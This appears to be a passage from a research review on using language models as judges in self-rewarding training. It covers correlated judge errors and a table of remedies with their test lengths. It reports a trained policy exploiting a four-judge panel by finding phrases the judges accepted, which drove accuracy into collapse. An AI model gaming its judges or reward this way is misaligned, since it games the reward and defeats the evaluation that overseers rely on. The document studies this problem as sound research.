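A separate judge helps if it catches errors that the policy's own judge misses. Suppose the second model solves each question itself and passes an answer that matches its own. It passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it passes is

$$q = w\,m$$

Here $w$ is the share of the policy's wrong answers on which the second model is also wrong, and $m$ is the chance that their wrong answers match.

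*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured the match rate $m$ on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, $m$ averaged 60%, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it averaged 42%, compared with 13%. If the second model also gets half of the policy's missed questions wrong, it passes 30% of the policy's wrong answers at a match rate of 60%, and 17% at a match rate of 33%.

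The judges in that study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. A judge that helps at first may therefore hold the policy back once the policy becomes more accurate than the judge, because the judge marks correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

Changing the type of judge may not reduce errors much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two types brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreements among the human raters.

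Adding judges didn't stop the policy from exploiting them either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of the live policy and three frozen models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

A stronger judge is more promising. Wang, Wang and colleagues got about the same results with a separate 6-billion-parameter judge as with self-judging, but much better results with a 13-billion-parameter judge.

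### How long researchers have tested these remedies

| Remedy | Longest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Softened preferences (Wang, He and colleagues) | Five rounds | Slight decline after the third |
| Rejected answers from the initial model (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | Four rounds, or two with the future model | Still improving |
| Restarting with new comparisons (Hahm and colleagues) | Five rounds | Less bias, slower gains in quality |
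| Preferring short answers (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | Four rounds | Length stayed steady |
| Updated rubric (Chen, Yan and colleagues) | At least nine rounds, with fixed weights | Better results on unseen tasks |
| Updated critic (Li and colleagues) | Continuous training, not separate rounds | Better than a frozen critic |
| Known answers in some judge prompts (Rentschler and Roberts) | One long period of training | No collapse |
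| Panel of four judges (Rentschler and Roberts) | One long period of training | Collapse |
| Outside rubrics (Yu and colleagues) | About 90 steps | Better at following instructions |

Chu and colleagues ran at least ten rounds with an updated judge, but the judge was a separate reward model. Of these tests, CREAM's is the longest in which a model trains on preferences from its own scores, with five rounds on models of about 7 billion parameters. Adding known answers to the judge's prompts takes few extra resources and worked well in one continuous run, but Rentschler and Roberts didn't test it over separate rounds of preference training.
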